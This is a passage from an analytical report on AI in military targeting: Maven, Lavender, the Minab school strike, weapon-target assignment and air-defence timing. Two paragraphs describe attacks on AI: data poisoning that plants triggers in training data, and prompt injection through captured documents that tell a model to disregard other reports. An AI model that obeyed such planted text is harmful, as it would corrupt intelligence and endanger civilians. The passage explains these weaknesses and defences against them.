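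The agent can't easily supply the likelihood ratio. Quartermasters may habitually ask for spare fuel. Suppose that fuel requests don't match the visible vehicles in 80 per cent of cases when other vehicles are hidden, and in 40 per cent when none are. A mismatch then only doubles the odds that vehicles are hidden, which raises a 10 per cent probability to 18 per cent. A fluent explanation from the model could easily leave the reader far more convinced than that.

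Davidovic also imagines a commander who thinks a hostage is on one of several lorries and asks the agent to work out which. Three cameras have picked up a little blue on one lorry, consistent with the hostage's clothes, and the agent gives a probable answer with its reasons. But three cameras detecting the same blue cloth are good evidence only that something on the lorry is blue. They are close to a single source on whether the hostage is there, and the agent has to recognise this from the content of the reports because their format doesn't show it.

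An agent with memory can give identical pictures different labels on different days. If its memory records that shade from trees altered the colour of a certain vehicle last time, it may accept a lower confidence score this time. The adjustment may be sensible, but the person at the screen never sees the reason for it. Davidovic sees this as part of a wider transfer of judgement from people to software.

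### What forces had in use by late 2026

Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management software of the American company Anduril, is built around a language-model agent, and considers it unclear how far such uses have progressed. The Maven Smart System is better documented. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone pictures, and analysts check the labels.

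Language models work on top of this. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, assistants that use an organisation's own data, and a toolkit for building more functions. A former technology chief of the programme said that language models can process thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns across time. The language model was Anthropic's Claude, and the press reported its use through Maven in the war with Iran. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and told its contractors to remove Claude. When CSIS wrote, in the first half of 2026, it was unclear which company's model would replace it.

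Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders could have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. So language models were already in use at the identification stage, as tools to search, sort and summarise what other software and people had labelled. The public evidence for an agent that decides by itself that three reports concern one convoy consists of plans and development projects, including the Pentagon's Agent Network and a $100 million prize for software that takes orders in plain language.

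Press accounts sometimes confuse Maven's role in strikes with a language model's role in finding targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. CSIS states that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven could have helped with all of those strikes even if a language model found none of the targets.

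The public accuracy figures for Maven date from before its vision models changed and language models were added. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article, recounts tests reported by Bloomberg in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Without the rate of false alarms and the share of real targets among the objects examined, readers cannot work out from these figures how often a flagged object was labelled correctly. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but the measurements it cites concern speed and staffing. The Pentagon appears to have published no error rates for the version it used against Iran.

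### Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed case of identifying people by score comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a system called Lavender that gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad. It looked for features that known members shared, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phones and addresses. The officers said that at its peak Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

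The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. The Israeli military described it on its website in 2023 as a tool for producing targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that it generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced 50 in Gaza in a year.

Accounts of Lavender conflict. The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said that officers treated the output almost as an order and usually spent only seconds on each name. Both sides agree that a system combined records about individuals, but disagree about whether it produced the judgement or only helped somebody reach it. The sources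 spoke anonymously, and the military has released no data that would settle the matter.

According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for general use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. There are reasons to doubt that it held. If one in twenty of the men with a score was a militant, and the system flagged 90 per cent of the militants, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 190 for nine flags in ten to be right. Phone habits and contacts are weak evidence for so fine a distinction, since those of police officers, rescue workers and militants' relatives are similar to those of militants. Abraham's sources named these groups among the errors, along with people who had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone.

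The labels may also have been faulty. One source said the engineers had labelled employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry as militants in the training data. A classifier trained this way will mark civil servants as militants, and a check that uses the same loose definition will count those results as correct.

### Old records, unfamiliar ground and planted evidence

An identification can also go out of date before anyone uses it. If one building in a hundred changes its use each year, nearly 10 per cent of the records are out of date after ten years and 18 per cent after twenty. US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. A database entry ordinarily keeps the same label however long the building goes unchecked, whereas a Kalman filter widens its uncertainty whenever no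 report arrives.

Image models also become less reliable when they are used in places that their training pictures don't cover. Early Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. Camouflage has a similar effect, and an enemy can use it deliberately. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". Developers can retrain a model on new pictures, but they may not have any at the start of a war, and the model's confidence scores can stay high even on scenes unlike those in its training data.

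An enemy may also tamper with training through data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the material from which a model learns. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a road-sign recogniser that worked normally until a stop sign carried a small sticker, which made it report a speed limit. Ordinary testing would miss such a flaw, because the test pictures don't contain the sticker. Large training sets offer less protection than one might expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to affect language models of very different sizes, although the attack only made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The main defence is to control where training data come from, which is hardest for the public material that intelligence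 services increasingly want to use.

Language models add another weakness because they receive their instructions and the documents they analyse as one stream of text. An enemy who expects a model to read captured papers, social media posts or radio transcripts can plant sentences that the model takes as instructions, for example to disregard other reports about a site. Engineers call this prompt injection, and no known method of training or filtering stops it completely. Planted text can also be false, like the forged orders that armies have left for each other to find for centuries. A human analyst may believe it too, but an agent can copy the falsehood into a hundred summaries within a minute, and later searches may return those summaries as separate sources. It helps to link every statement to its original document and to require confirmation from a sensor that doesn't read text. Webcams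 in Odesa provided this kind of check on the false ship positions.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children (Yeung 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood at the edge of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound that US forces were attacking at the time.

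President Trump first blamed Iran, without evidence. The research group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Within a week, the military's initial damage assessments indicated that US forces were responsible, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Washington has not formally accepted responsibility.

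The building had once been part of the base. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), shows that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. But the analyst's tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

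Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If the reviewers kept returning to the same entry and the same old pictures, the later reviews added no evidence to the first, just as the second launcher detector adds none when it repeats the first one's results.

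Central Command prepared the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to sources cited in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The platform for developing targets displayed alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If they are right, the users went ahead even though the software had shown them that the identification was doubtful.

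In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States had acted with "recklessness" in targeting the building. On the mission's account, American forces aimed at the school building without properly verifying what it was, and the missiles did not stray from the base. This fits the leaks from Washington, which describe a deliberate strike on a building that the planners took for part of the base. The mission had no access to Iran and worked from images, documents and interviews. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find its report credible.

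The Pentagon's own inquiry could reveal more, but the Pentagon still hadn't published it in late October. The investigating officer submitted a first version to Central Command in April. By early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years.

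The public evidence on whether AI played a part therefore comes from leaks. In March, sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*), and officials quoted by the *New York Times* spoke of "human error in wartime". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, which compares Minab with American strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people there in 2021.

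EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the strike.

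The two sets of leaks can both be true. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and Maven then apparently passed it on in a form that looked like a new finding. In none of these accounts did an image classifier or a language model mistake the school for a base. The school might also have been hit without Maven, since Kaine's letter refers to target lists drawn up before the war. On the public evidence, it is plausible but not established that AI played a part in the strike. If it did, it passed on an old human error faster and made it look more authoritative.

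The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, and the targeting process includes more public information. Such a check could have caught the error at Minab, where the play area had been visible on Google Earth for nine years. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a person has to enter every correction before the next planner relies on the record.

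## From the fused picture to a strike

Once analysts accept that a track is a rocket launcher, somebody has to decide whether to attack it, with which weapon, and what to leave alone in the meantime. American staffs used to do this by copying data between eight or nine separate programs, according to a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted by CSIS. The Maven Smart System combines these steps in one program. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. All US combatant commands now use the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

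### One target through Maven

Suppose the lorry has reached the launcher it was supplying, and a drone films the two together. A vision model marks the launcher, and an analyst has to confirm or correct the label. The value of this check depends on the analyst and the time available. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each object.

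The confirmed launcher then becomes a nomination, a proposal to attack it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the next steps in exercises of the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that developed Maven for artillery. The staff narrow the candidates down to lawful targets, rank them by priority and assign them to units that can fire. Maven passes the request up the chain of command so that nobody has to retype it, but people still decide whether the launcher is a lawful target.

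In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, CSIS reports, the user selects the target, then chooses a weapon by comparing nearby forces on time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can also rank them. If the launcher is about to fire, a battery that can hit it in three minutes should come first. If it has parked for the night, a drone that needs forty minutes to arrive but has the fuel to watch the site before the strike may be the better choice. All three criteria describe the attacker's own forces. Maven can also show data on civilians in the area, but the commander has to weigh that data separately unless someone builds it into the ranking.

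Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that Maven sends the approved fire order directly to the artillery's command system and uses data from that system to show which batteries are available. The user then watches the result through the same drone and satellite feeds, and analysts store a damage assessment for the next round. Smoke, a decoy or an intact roof over a burnt-out building can make the damage assessment the least certain step.

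Joining the steps removes a common source of error, since people can mistype a coordinate at every manual transfer. It also gives them fewer chances to notice something odd. Fewer people now handle a wrong label between the database and the battery, as apparently happened with the outdated label of the school at Minab.

### What the language models add

Maven's language models mostly handle questions and text. CSIS describes a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed courses of action and advanced one of them from the same window. The demonstration illustrated what Palantir then planned for the product. By March 2026 the company was showing drone-sensor detections going straight to an agent, which then recommended next steps. Maven's former technology chief told Manson that the models also help analysts interpret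 what an enemy intends.

AI may save as much time on a more routine task, checking intelligence against disclosure rules, which American officers must do before sharing it with an ally. These checks are notoriously slow. Maven includes a library of the rules that a language model can search. A mistake in applying them could leak a secret, but it would not put a building on a target list.

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official evidently meant the whole process of finding and preparing targets. Engineers have an older and more exact tool for one part of that process, matching many weapons to many targets.

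### Matching weapons to targets

Ranking weapons for one target at a time can go wrong as soon as there are two targets, because the best weapon for the first may be the only good one for the second. Operations researchers call the joint problem weapon-target assignment. In its basic form, as Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state it, the software looks for the assignment that minimises:

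Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it. xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. For each target, Π multiplies the chances that the assigned weapons fail, which gives the target's chance of survival. Σ adds up the values of all targets, each weighted by that chance, to give the total value the attacker can expect to leave standing. Each weapon must go to exactly one target.

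Suppose the launcher has a value of 10 and the lorry, still full of rockets, a value of 6. The attacker has one missile and one armed drone. The missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and a 70 per cent chance of destroying the lorry. The drone's chances are 60 and 30 per cent. With two weapons and two targets, there are only four plans.

| Plan | Launcher | Lorry | Expected value left |
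|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at launcher, drone at lorry | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Missile at lorry, drone at launcher | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | **5.8** |
| Both at launcher | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Both at lorry | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.26 | 11.26 |

The missile is better used on the lorry and the drone on the launcher, even though the missile is the better weapon and the launcher the more valuable target. The drone is a tolerable substitute for the missile against the launcher but a poor one against the lorry.

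The answer depends on the quality of its inputs, and the target values are judgements. If the commander valued the lorry at slightly less than 5 instead of 6, the two weapons would swap targets. Multiplying the chances of failure also assumes that the weapons fail independently, as *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states. If both weapons use the same wrong coordinates, both will miss, and the launcher's true chance of surviving a double attack is much higher than the 8 per cent in the third plan.

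The basic version also requires every weapon to be assigned to a target, so holding fire is never an option. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models* allows weapons to stay unused and adds a penalty for each one fired. With a penalty of 5 per weapon, the best plan in the example is to fire the missile at the launcher and keep the drone. A planner could include expected harm to civilians in the same way, but would have to put a number on it. The formula also leaves out uncertainty about what the target is. If the launcher is really a crane lorry, the calculation will still produce a plan to destroy it.

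Four plans can be listed in a table, but ten weapons and ten targets already allow ten billion. The problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast for every large case. Pytlak and colleagues report that solving it in the form given above takes at least several tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets. Reformulating the problem makes it much faster to solve. One method takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and approximates the remaining curve with a few straight segments. Another treats each possible group of weapons for a target as a single option and generates only the groups that could improve the plan. With such methods, software can efficiently solve cases with more than 10,000 weapons and targets, so computing power is seldom the obstacle, at least while the situation doesn't change.

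### When the situation changes

If air defences shoot down the drone before either weapon has struck, sending the missile to the launcher leaves 8 (2 plus the untouched lorry's 6), while letting it continue to the lorry leaves 11.8. The missile should therefore switch to the launcher, although nothing has happened to it or to either target. If the attacker had lost the missile instead, the drone would have kept its original target.

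Solving the problem again after each such event is the simplest form of adaptive orchestration. Orchestration means assigning sensors, weapons or software agents to tasks and coordinating them. Here the software only reruns the same formula on a shorter list of weapons.

The attacker can also plan for the new information in advance. Air defenders use a cycle called "shoot-look-shoot", in which they fire, check the result and only then commit the next weapon. In the example, the best sequence is to send the drone against the launcher and wait. If the drone succeeds (a 60 per cent chance), the missile goes to the lorry and 1.8 remains. If it fails, the missile goes to the launcher and 8 remains. The average is 4.28, about a quarter less than the 5.8 left by the best simultaneous attack.

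That gain depends on how accurate the damage assessment is. Every mistaken report either wastes the missile on a wreck or spares a working launcher. If the assessment were wrong more than about 38 per cent of the time, an attacker who followed it would do worse than one who never looked. The lorry may also drive away while the attacker waits.

For longer operations, Pytlak and colleagues use a receding horizon, a technique from control engineering. The software plans several stages ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again when new targets have appeared. If it replans often, small changes in the estimates can make it switch back and forth between two plans that are almost equally good, and a missile that keeps changing course between two targets may reach neither.

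In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center tried to reduce such switching with a language model. At set intervals, their simulation sends the model the positions of interceptors, incoming threats and defended sites, and the model returns an assignment. A conventional guidance law steers the interceptors in between. They argue that the fixed weights in older methods are brittle and that a model can take the wider situation into account, and they report steadier assignments. But their simulation gives the model the true position of every object, so it leaves out errors in tracking and identification. An exact solver also guarantees the best assignment for the numbers it receives, which a language model can't do. A sensible system would use the language model to translate a commander's wishes into values and limits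 that people can read and correct, and leave the assignment to the solver.

Real plans have many more constraints than the example. In the American air campaign cycle, the target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that adding a target late means taking aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the plans for tankers, escorts and radio. They expect software to produce a new schedule in minutes and shorten the scheduling stage from 12–18 hours to a few hours, most of them for human review. They base this forecast on an analogy with parcel companies, which have their data in order, whereas military planners may not have the data they need to hand. In one of their illustrations, a target requires four cruise missiles and a squadron has two jets that can carry two each. The plan works only if both pilots are qualified to use that missile, and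 today a planner may have to phone the squadron to find out.

### Agents that also direct the sensors

Weapon assignment treats the fused picture as fixed. Researchers have extended the problem to sensors, choosing both the sensor that follows a target and the weapon that attacks it in one calculation. In the example, a second drone that could reliably confirm whether the launcher was destroyed would be worth 1.52 units of value, the difference between 5.8 and 4.28. If the drone's present task is worth less than that, it should switch to this one.

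A language-model agent could go further, because nobody has to list every possible sensor task beforehand. If the only evidence for the launcher is a single blurred picture, the agent could request a radar pass and revise the proposed strike if the radar finds nothing. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, outline such a system for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating agent splits each request into subtasks for specialised agents, each with access to a limited set of data and tools. The agents may suggest moving surveillance assets, but a person must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems before it is carried out.

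The design has not been built, and Braga and colleagues acknowledge that its main weakness is long tasks. Agents do well on short tasks, but on long ones they forget earlier information and build on their own mistakes.

When software controls the sensors, it also affects the evidence that people later see. If an agent keeps sending drones to places where it predicts launchers, most of the launchers it finds will be there, and the picture will seem to confirm the prediction. Places that no drone visits produce no evidence either way. One remedy is to reserve some flights for areas chosen at random or by a person. An agent could also search as thoroughly for evidence against a target as for evidence supporting it. This would improve on a hurried staff, but only if the agent's designers measure success by something other than the number of targets it finds.

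### Twenty people, a thousand targets

In the best-known comparison involving Maven, Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell. Her study draws on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and on one development exercise that the researchers attended. It focuses on how the army built the software. She deliberately leaves out operational details and gives no rate of correct or mistaken targets for either cell. Some of the reduction in staff may also come from better networks and twenty years of other improvements. The comparison has since appeared in many places, including CSIS's guide and Probasco's later work, but they all repeat the same finding.

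During the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and developers working beside them improved it. The army aimed to make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, even if all 20 did nothing else.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which would mean about 100 a day. But The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) calls the same total nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, which implies more than 500 targets then. The two comparisons may measure different things, such as how many targets a staff can prepare in a day and how many aircraft hit from lists drawn up over months.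 "Tenfold" is hard to interpret until somebody publishes the definitions. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, regardless of the software.

GZERO Media, citing Manson, says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. This may well be the same fivefold gain that the anonymous official described, since both claims come from Manson's reporting. "Process" is also undefined, and could mean anything from sorting a detection into a list to preparing a complete proposal for a strike. Similarly, 179 data feeds supplied Maven in 2024, but that figure does not show how many of them were independent of one another.

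Taken at face value, 5,000 targets a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 417 hours a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could provide that many people, but it would lose much of the staff saving for which Maven is known.

Ammunition is another limit. Defense One reports that Stanley said the war had shown the Pentagon's need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting will soon empty the artillery's stocks unless resupply speeds up too, and units' reports on their remaining ammunition are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate.

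### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published something closer to a controlled comparison, from a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies build planning tools alongside military crews, and the Air Force compares the crews' work with and without the tools.

| Trial | Task | With software | People alone | Published quality |
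|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | About 8 seconds | About 16 minutes | Accuracy "on par"; 70% of one tool's recommendations valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up a course of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked planning steps | Five or six taskings an hour | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | None |

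The second sprint dealt with the matching problem from the worked example. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, far more than a commander can read, so the ranking matters more than the count. The department also wrote that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. A Space Force general who took part was more reserved, saying in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machine produced ten options to the crew's three but that not all of them were viable. One kind of mistake was choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. An experienced officer would catch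 that quickly, but checking ten options takes up part of the 16 minutes saved.

In the third sprint, which produced the most impressive results, the best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time and the crews' 48 per cent, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by the public affairs office of the wing that hosts the trials. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems under stress, with about 20 pages of briefing documents to absorb beforehand. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the briefing data so that its software could read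 them.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' rates. The crews' 48 per cent reflects how hard the test was for them and is weak evidence of how they perform in their usual work. The trial does show that software can take in a new set of documents and apply all of it within a minute, which tired people cannot do.

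Drawing up a course of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If software did all 13 steps with the best tool's error rate, and the errors were independent, about 67 per cent of plans would have no errors. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The trial of May 2026, a "multi-decision" sprint or MASH, began to link the steps. One tool proposed what could be done to a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. The Air Force's research laboratory built an orchestrator that passed data between the different companies' products. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and, a week later, could complete five or six in that time. The team had practised during that week and the developers had kept revising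 the tools, so the software alone may not explain the whole gain. In a sprint in July 2026, the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working, which is a good test of whether a plan can adapt. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) mentions that software recorded performance in real time, but gives no results. Unlike the trials with less orchestration, these two have no public error rates.

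### Accuracy and military effect

Speed and volume are easy to measure because the software logs them. Accuracy is harder to measure because somebody has to establish afterwards what each target was. In an exercise the organisers know the answer, but in a war the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy territory. The old public accuracy figures for Maven cover only the labelling of objects, not whole strikes.

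Military effect is even harder to measure, and strike counts can be misleading. All four plans in the table of missiles and drones use two weapons, yet the worst leaves almost twice as much value standing as the best. A useful measure would compare how many launchers still fire the next day with how many would have fired under slower planning. Nobody has published such a comparison for Maven in the war with Iran.

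Ukraine has gone further in recording results. Its Delta system, started by volunteers and now the armed forces' common battlefield software, puts drone video, satellite pictures and reports from units on one shared map. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count it among the systems that use AI to sort intelligence for targeting. Drone units also upload video of their hits, and officials award points for confirmed hits. The units can exchange these points for new equipment. Video of every claimed hit is better evidence than a tally of strikes, but it is still biased towards hits that drones can film and the scheme rewards. It also doesn't show how much of the result was due to Delta rather than the drones and their pilots.

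Washington wants to adapt as quickly as Ukraine does. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to handle both the purchase of drones and other uncrewed systems and their use in operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that requires the team to consult Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command is to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost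 the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States. Cheaper weapons lower the cost of each shot in the assignment formula, so a solver will recommend attacks on targets that were not worth a missile before.

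## Air and missile defence in seconds

A ship's crew under missile attack may have less than half a minute to respond, whereas a staff planning a strike can often wait for another drone to pass over the target. Armed forces therefore let machines fire without waiting for human approval in air defence long before they considered it elsewhere, and the case for doing so is strongest here. Air defence also has some of the best-documented accidents, because the systems record their measurements and investigators have published part of that data.

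### How long a ship has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. Engineers estimate the distance at which a radar can first see it with a standard formula:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres, and d is in kilometres. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, d is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 28 seconds.

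The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the software needs five seconds to confirm a track and another five to identify it and prepare a launcher. The captain wants to destroy the missile at least five kilometres away so that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 92 s | 28 s |
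| Missile's last 5 km | −17 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | −5 s | −5 s |
| Confirming the track | −5 s | −5 s |
| Identification and launch preparation | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a person | 60 s | 8 s |

An officer with a minute to decide can look at the track and ask a question about it, but with eight seconds she can do little more than press a button. She has even less time if the crew must allow for a second interceptor in case the first one misses. If the crew needs five seconds to see the result of the first shot, 47 seconds remain against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the ship would have to launch its first interceptor two seconds before the radar could detect the missile. If eight of the slower missiles arrive together, the officer's minute allows less than eight seconds for each.

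A higher radar helps more than a faster computer. From an aircraft at 9,000 metres, a sufficiently powerful radar could detect the same missile 400 kilometres away, which gives 22 minutes at the slower speed. The ship gains that time only if it receives the aircraft's tracking data on the missile promptly and the software matches the data to the right object.

Whether automatic fire is justified depends on what else the track could be, as well as on how little time there is. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 100 sailors, and interceptors stop four missiles in five. If the track might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing saves lives on average once the probability of a missile exceeds about 2 per cent. If it might be an airliner with 290 people, the probability has to exceed 78 per cent. Airliners don't cruise five metres above the waves, so firing automatically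 at a sea-skimming track carries almost no risk of killing anyone by mistake. The same rule is much harder to justify for a track at 12,000 feet, which could be an airliner.

### Operating modes and their limits

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes, described in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience. Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

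Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. It was designed to fight at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit and a wasted shot matters little compared with a nuclear explosion. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. The army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode, but the ballistic missiles of the 1991 Gulf War left too little time for anything else, and success made the army complacent. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does next.

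Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, allows finer settings. The crew enters rules, known as doctrine statements, that apply to tracks according to their speed, height, heading and distance. Some rules just raise an alarm, others prepare an engagement but leave the launch to an officer, and the most automatic ones fire the weapon unless somebody intervenes.

Close-in guns are the last resort. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in five seconds. In automatic mode, the Phalanx searches, tracks and fires by itself, but only at objects that approach the ship within a set speed range, and a "hold fire" control stops it. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) covers similar weapons from other countries, such as the Russian AK-630M.

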